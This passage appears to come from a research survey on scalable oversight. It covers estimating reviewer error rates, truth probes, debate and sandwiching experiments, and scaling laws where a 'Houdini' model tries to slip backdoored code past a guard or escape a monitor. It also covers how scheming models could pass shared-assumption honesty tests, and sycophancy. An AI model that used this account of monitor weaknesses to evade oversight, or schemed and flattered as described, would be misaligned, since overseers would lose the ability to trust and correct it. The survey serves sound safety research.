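How many errors reviewers catch also depends on the kind of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93, so pooling reviewers helps even when they miss some of the same errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. If the worst flaw in a research strategy is that it omits a promising option, reviewers may miss that flaw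 even if they find nearly every planted mistake in the text. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

Two reviewers can estimate the number of errors in a text without planting any, by comparing what they find. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) describes a formula that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and they have *c* in common, the text contains about *ab*/*c* errors. If they find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, the estimate is 40. Together they have found 36, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to an 1896 estimate of fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

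Pólya's formula assumes that the proofreaders find errors independently. Its estimate is too low when some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a text has 40 easy errors, which each proofreader has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each proofreader finds about 40 errors, and about 33 of them are the same, so together they find about 47. The formula estimates a total of about 49, which suggests that only about 2 errors remain, but about 33 do. The same problem could easily arise with two AI reviewers that had similar training.

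False alarms instead raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, so researchers overestimate the population. If each proofreader in the first example also reports 6 false alarms that the other doesn't, the estimate rises from 40 to 36 × 30/18 = 60.

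### Predicting which answers are wrong

A company may care more about which answers to trust than about the overall error rate. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tests simple programs, called assessors, that predict from a question alone whether a model will answer it correctly. An assessor learns from the model's marked answers to earlier questions. It then rejects new questions that the model seems too likely to get wrong, and the researchers measure how many it can accept while keeping the error rate on those questions below a chosen limit.

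Most assessors did little better than chance on MMLU-Pro, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. One assessor for GPT-4o could accept 81% of the questions with an error limit of 20%, but only 22% with a limit of 10% and none with a limit of 5%. The 81% is high in large part because GPT-4o was right about three quarters of the time without an assessor.

Assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks they hadn't trained on. The best assessor could accept about half of the questions with the error rate limited to 20%, and 4% of them with it limited to 10%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o was not among the models tested on those tasks. An assessor for uncheckable work would also have to train on other tasks, and nobody could measure whether the questions it accepted had a low error rate.

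Other predictors use the model's internal activity. To build a truth probe, researchers record this activity as the model reads statements that they know to be true or false, and fit a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They then apply the classifier to new statements. If models represent truth in the same way on every subject, a probe could detect an answer that the model represents as false, even when no person can check it.

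Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested common probes on 16 open models, with statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The probes did not find a reliable signal of truth that transferred between settings, and sometimes simply asking the model worked better. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad blame three assumptions behind the usual design:

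- It treats truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one scale. A statement about an invented city is neither true nor false to the model, but a two-way probe may confidently label it as one or the other.
- It assumes that the model knows what the researchers know. If the model has never come across a city, a label saying where the city is doesn't describe anything the model has learned.
- It usually looks for the signal at the last word or punctuation mark, although the signal may appear earlier.

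Their own probe adds a third category, "neither", and searches the whole statement for the signal. A better probe would still reveal at most what the model has learned, which can be wrong. If the training data contained a popular mistake, such as physicists' belief in the aether in 1880, the probe would classify it as true. Probes may also fail on errors that training has made persuasive. The method that Wen and colleagues tested on faulty programs failed in this way (section 6).

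### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but several can each recognize some wrong ones. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the heart isn't the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements.

Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the specialist's own answer is the right one. When the specialist says no, they record whether the model avoided that answer. A model that is right always avoids it. A model that is wrong has a (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1) chance of avoiding it, because the specialist has ruled out one of the *K* − 1 wrong answers at random. If *q*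 is the share of ruled-out answers that the model avoids, its accuracy is therefore

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids 90% of the ruled-out answers has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The 90% alone would be badly misleading, since a model that was never right would still avoid 67% of the ruled-out answers. The estimate is also less precise than one from ordinary marks, and at 70% accuracy with four options it needs nearly four times as many judgements to be equally precise.

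The specialist must be chosen at random. If specialists ruled out only obviously wrong answers, even a weak model might avoid them all, and the formula would give it an accuracy of 100%. The formula also magnifies errors, so an error of one percentage point in *q* becomes three points in *A* with four options and nine points with ten. Specialists must therefore be very reliable when they rule an answer out, though they don't need to know which answer is right.

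This method is the only one here that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate on questions that no single expert can answer. It requires a fixed list of options, exactly one of which is right, and a specialist for each option. A difficult diagnosis can come close to meeting these requirements, but a request for a five-year research strategy doesn't.

### Questions with no right answer

Some questions, such as how much a cleaner river is worth, have no ground truth. Economists have studied such questions for decades using stated-preference surveys, which ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost. Since no market price exists to check the answers against, economists test whether the answers change when they should. Alexander and Kling (2026) applied these tests to six language models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*.

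The models advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner water in exchange for a yearly tax over five years. Support should fall as the tax rises. A plan that includes everything in a smaller plan and covers a larger area should be worth at least as much as the smaller one. Richer households should be willing to pay at least as much as poorer ones. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first trials, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini did so 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often valued cleaner water for a whole region less than cleaner water for the local area within it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every one of these tests that the researchers could score.

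But the two newest models' estimates of the value of cleaner water were about four and six times those of people in the original survey. The tests can't show whether the models or the people were closer to a sensible value. A model could also pass by applying a rule of thumb that ignores the policy's details, such as a fixed share of income. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct.

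Failing is more informative, because an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more water than for less has made a mistake whatever the water is worth. A company could test research advice in the same way. If it doubles a project's stated cost and changes nothing else, the model shouldn't rate the project more highly. It could also test for sycophancy by telling the model in one version of the request that the chief executive favors a project, and in another that the chief executive opposes it. If the recommendation follows the chief executive's opinion each time, the company knows the model is being sycophantic without knowing whether the project deserves funding.

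## Extending oversight results beyond what experts can judge

A company that has no known answers to check a model's research advice against can still try to help its staff judge the advice better. Scalable oversight methods (section 1) for doing this include AI critics, debates between models, and splitting a hard question into easier ones. Researchers need known answers to measure whether a method helps, but developers want to use it where nobody has the answers, so the judges' error rate in the first case has to predict their error rate in the second (section 2). Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, acknowledge that methods that do well in such experiments may work only where ground truth is available.

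Researchers have little experience overseeing AI work that experts cannot judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues that people can still understand what current models do by reading their work directly.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed sandwiching (section 1) in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2022. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. A non-expert wants something done but can't do it or judge it unaided. A model can do the task but may not do what the non-expert wants. An expert can judge the result reliably but takes no part in the work. Researchers give the non-expert the method under test and compare the result with what expert supervision would have achieved, a comparison similar to the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong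 training (section 6).

Zhou and colleagues used this design to test a method that asks users a series of simple questions about the website they want. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting plan met 55% of the user's requirements, up from 36% with ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose only from 57% to 62%. Models played the users and did most of the marking, so these figures also depend on how well models can stand in for people.

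Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suspect a less encouraging explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. On the MMLU exam, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

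With that strategy, the pair can outscore both the person and the model without the person catching any of the model's errors. Suppose a person knows 30 of 100 answers, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, the pair gets 30 + 49 = 79 right. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in the experiment's reading-comprehension task.

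### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a judge faces a question with two possible answers. One model argues for the first answer and another, often a copy of it, argues for the second. They attack each other's arguments for a set number of rounds, and then the judge chooses an answer. If developers use debate for training, the winner earns the reward. Debate is meant to help a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone recognize it once an opponent points it out, so that honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones.

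*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate using questions about stories that the debaters could quote but the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

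Both teams also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider this a weak comparison, because it mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues found no consistent overall advantage for debate when the consultant instead argued for the answer it preferred. Judges were more accurate with debate when that answer was wrong, and less accurate when it was right.

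A judge's overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most for safety. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions. A judge who always agrees with it is 90% accurate but accepts every wrong answer. If a debate leads the judge to reject five of the ten wrong answers and eight of the right ones, accuracy falls to 87%, but the false acceptance rate falls from 100% to 50%.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much a method favors a truthful model over a lying one:

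score difference = ln *p*ₜ − ln *p*ₗ.

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and *p*ₗ is the probability when it argues for the falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. For a judge who always believes the model, the difference is zero, however accurate the model is. In a small test on school arithmetic, debate scored best, and a judge who could question a single consultant did worse than a judge with no help.

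### What the judges lack

Experimenters have to handicap the judge to imitate supervision of a more capable model, and the benefit of debate depends on how they do it. Khan and colleagues hid a text from the judge, Kenton and colleagues also used weaker models as judges, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator only to the debaters. A debater can largely make up for a hidden text by quoting the right passage, which the judge can understand, but it is harder to make up for years of training the judge lacks. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), doubts that methods like debate would enable ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

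The research directors in our example can read every document the model has read, but they don't know which projects will succeed, and no passage in those documents contains the answer. Their situation is more like the tasks on which Kenton and colleagues found mixed results than like the tasks with hidden stories.

Newer experiments also give mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Most of the weaker language models did not improve by a comparable amount, and some became less accurate. Human judges' accuracy on related subtopics rose from 51% to 58%. The paper reports this as a transfer of the benefit, but the rise has a p-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence of transfer.

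Even where debate helps, another method may work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that weak AI judges were more accurate in 10 of 12 conditions when the two stronger models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. But the collaborative method works only if both models are honest, whereas debate is meant to work even if one lies.

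### When the judge already knows the model's answer

In many of these experiments the judge doesn't know which answer the model would give on its own, whereas a company's reviewers usually know this and know that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments under these conditions, using two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time.

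In the first, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers. They rejected the original answer in 72 of the 192 cases where it was wrong, which implies a false acceptance rate of 62.5%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. Reading arguments for both sides beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy.

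In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Giving the freelancers research questions suggested by GPT-4 did not help overall.

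People have sometimes done better than the model they were judging. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) showed participants pairs of answers that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, had given to exam questions most participants found too hard.

| What the judges received | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Model's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
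| Conversation with GPT-3.5 (Recchia and colleagues) | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and web research (Recchia and colleagues) | 73%, with web research | 74% | 75% |
| Two AI answers, mathematics (Wen, Lou and colleagues) | 44% | 69% | 63% |
| Two AI answers, English (Wen, Lou and colleagues) | 34% | 67% | 66% |

The 73% comes from only ten people, but it suggests that the freelancers gained little from seeing GPT-4's answers. In mathematics, judges were right 70% of the time when they also read AI critiques of the answers, and 66% of the time when they read critiques of those critiques as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that each added layer of criticism keeps helping.

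The models in these experiments are old and the aids were simple, so better tools might produce larger gains. But confirmation bias could still be a serious problem in a safety review. Someone evaluating whether a highly capable model is safe probably expects the model's answer to be yes, and may believe that answer before any debate begins.

### How oversight scales with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how far a weaker overseer can be behind and still succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a "guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Each model gets one Elo rating as a guard and another as a Houdini, and the guard's chance of winning is

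1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₕ − *E*_g)/400)),

where *E*ₕ and *E*_g are the two players' ratings in that game. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11.

They then relate these ratings to general capability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. Below some minimum level of capability, a model can't play the game and its rating is flat. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with capability until further capability no longer helps. Oversight gets easier as models improve if the guards' line is steeper than the Houdinis', and harder if it is flatter.

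| Game | What the overseer must do | Success at a gap of 400 general Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot malicious behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

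Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge guessing at random would win 50% of the time. Stronger models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters, which is more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues caution that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers already. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their malicious programs worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect.

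The success rates in the table account for the use of a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal general capability, each point of general capability adds one point to both ratings, and the target model is 800 points more capable than the first guard. A single check then succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 0.76⁴, or 33%, of the time. Splitting the gap into steps helps here, but it would make failure more likely if guards had no initial advantage.

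Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue without leveling off. They also multiply the steps' success rates as if the steps were independent, though they acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other. The chain could succeed up to 76% of the time if the four checks tended to fail together, but only about 4% of the time if no two ever did. The models were instructed to behave deceptively in simple games, so the percentages are not estimates for real supervision.

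### Convincing safety assessments that are wrong

AI companies hope to use AI agents for alignment research. Each generation of agents would help produce the evidence that the next is safe, and people would gradually hand over more of the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent sabotages the research. The assessment they consider is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

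They expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, as in the experiments on persuasive wrong answers (section 6). Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file `scheming_test.py`, so the model under test can see what the test is for. Some arguments may rely on concepts that people can't understand, and reviewers could end up reading each paper quickly because there is so much AI research to review.

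Even if every paper is sound, combining them can lead to a wrong conclusion. Agents with the same weights and training tend to share errors (section 8), and papers by different agents may share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how models behave.

A hypothetical example shows how little the extra papers may add. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper reports that it passed a different honesty test. An honest model always passes. If the theory the papers share is right, a scheming model has a 10% chance of passing each test. There is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the tests don't measure honesty and a scheming model passes them all.

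A scheming model passes the first test with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28, so after one paper the chance that the model is scheming falls from 50% to 0.28/1.28, or 22%. After all ten papers, that chance is 17%. Someone who treated the papers as independent would calculate 0.28¹⁰, or about three in a million. A hundred more papers of the same kind would leave the chance of scheming at 17%, while research that cut the chance that the theory is wrong to 5% would lower the chance of scheming to about 5%.

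In practice nobody knows the 20%, and some shared assumptions may go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't solve this. Debate can reduce a claim to one step that a judge can check, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain results, and someone has to judge how they depend on each other. An agent could instead select a few key papers, but then people would have to trust its selection.

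### The case for small steps

Leike, who proposed building AI systems to help with alignment research (section 2), thinks people don't need to align superintelligent systems directly. In the January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, Leike sets the easier goal of building a model that is as good at alignment research as human researchers and that they trust to do it well. Researchers could still understand its work because it would be in their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align superintelligent systems, such a model could too, and faster.

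Leike expects current models to reach this point gradually, with safeguards improving alongside them. The post reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned during 2025, according to audits in which one model tries to provoke misbehavior and another grades the result. But Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite devoting much of that year's oversight research to them.

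Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that people judge by whether it improves a number, work they judge through experiments and predictions, as in ordinary science, and conceptual work, which they can judge only by thinking about it. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. The automated researchers could then improve the tools for judging conceptual work. They could also study how models behave on tasks that people judge well, to learn to predict how those models will behave on tasks that people judge badly. Carlsmith considers failure plausible but thinks the plan has a real chance of working.

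The plan for small steps depends on each step being very reliable. If each of ten handovers between generations of models independently has a 95% chance of being based on a sound assessment, the chance that all ten assessments are sound is only about 60%. Raising that to 95% requires about 99.5% per handover. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.5%, researchers would need about 600 comparable cases without a failure, but there will be only a few handovers.

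Even if a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, its main research argument may be the first that no expert can follow. The reviewers' error rate on earlier work may then not apply. Leike's plan avoids this problem at the first handover, when researchers can still read everything. After that, it relies on the automated researcher's ability to judge work that people can't.

Leike suggests compensating for weak judgment by having models replicate important results many times. A commenter on the post objects that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may share mistakes that replication would not remove (section 8). The commenter adds that even routine coding involves many small judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. If so, the research Carlsmith classes as experimental involves some of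 the same hard-to-check judgments as conceptual research.

Bowkis and colleagues' argument has gaps too. They think people judge this kind of research badly, but people would then misjudge human research as well, so keeping agents out would not remove the problem. They give reasons to expect more undetected errors from agents, but no measured rate for either agents or people. They also argue that alignment research lacks safe feedback, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. That is a strong point about very capable models. Developers can find mistakes more safely with weaker models, as Leike's examples from 2025 suggest, but methods that work on those models may fail on stronger ones.

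Both sides therefore need to know how results generalize. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on stand-in tasks, and the lessons would also have to carry over to tasks that nobody can mark. Carlsmith would use the same kind of evidence to decide when to trust automated researchers. The evidence doesn't yet support precise predictions, since transfer in the training experiments ranged from nearly complete to none (section 6). *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) raises a separate objection to plans that rely on automated research. It disputes the assumption that alignment progress is limited mainly by researchers' capability and will therefore speed up as models improve.

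### What a safety argument has to state

Suppose a developer argues that a model's safety research is reliable because reviewers with AI help missed only 5% of the errors in a test. Before anyone can apply that figure to research that experts can't judge, the developer has to state:

- what the 5% is meant to predict: the level of missed errors in real use, the ranking of different review methods, or the effect of an improvement;
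- who decided what counted as an error in the test, and how often they were wrong;
- whether the test used the current model's own errors, and whether developers have since trained the model on reviewers' approval (section 6);
- how often a check passes a false claim when people carry it out properly, and how often people carry it out wrongly, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats as separate rates;
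- how the reviewers compare with someone who accepts everything the model says, with separate figures for right and wrong answers;
- what the reviewers in the test lacked, such as a document, time or training, and whether reviewers of the real research lack the same thing;
- which assumptions the pieces of evidence share, and how likely the conclusion is to be wrong if one of those assumptions fails;
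- how many models in a row have vouched for the next, and whether their failures could coincide;
- why the rate should stay near 5% on work that nobody can mark, and what result on checkable work would show that it doesn't.
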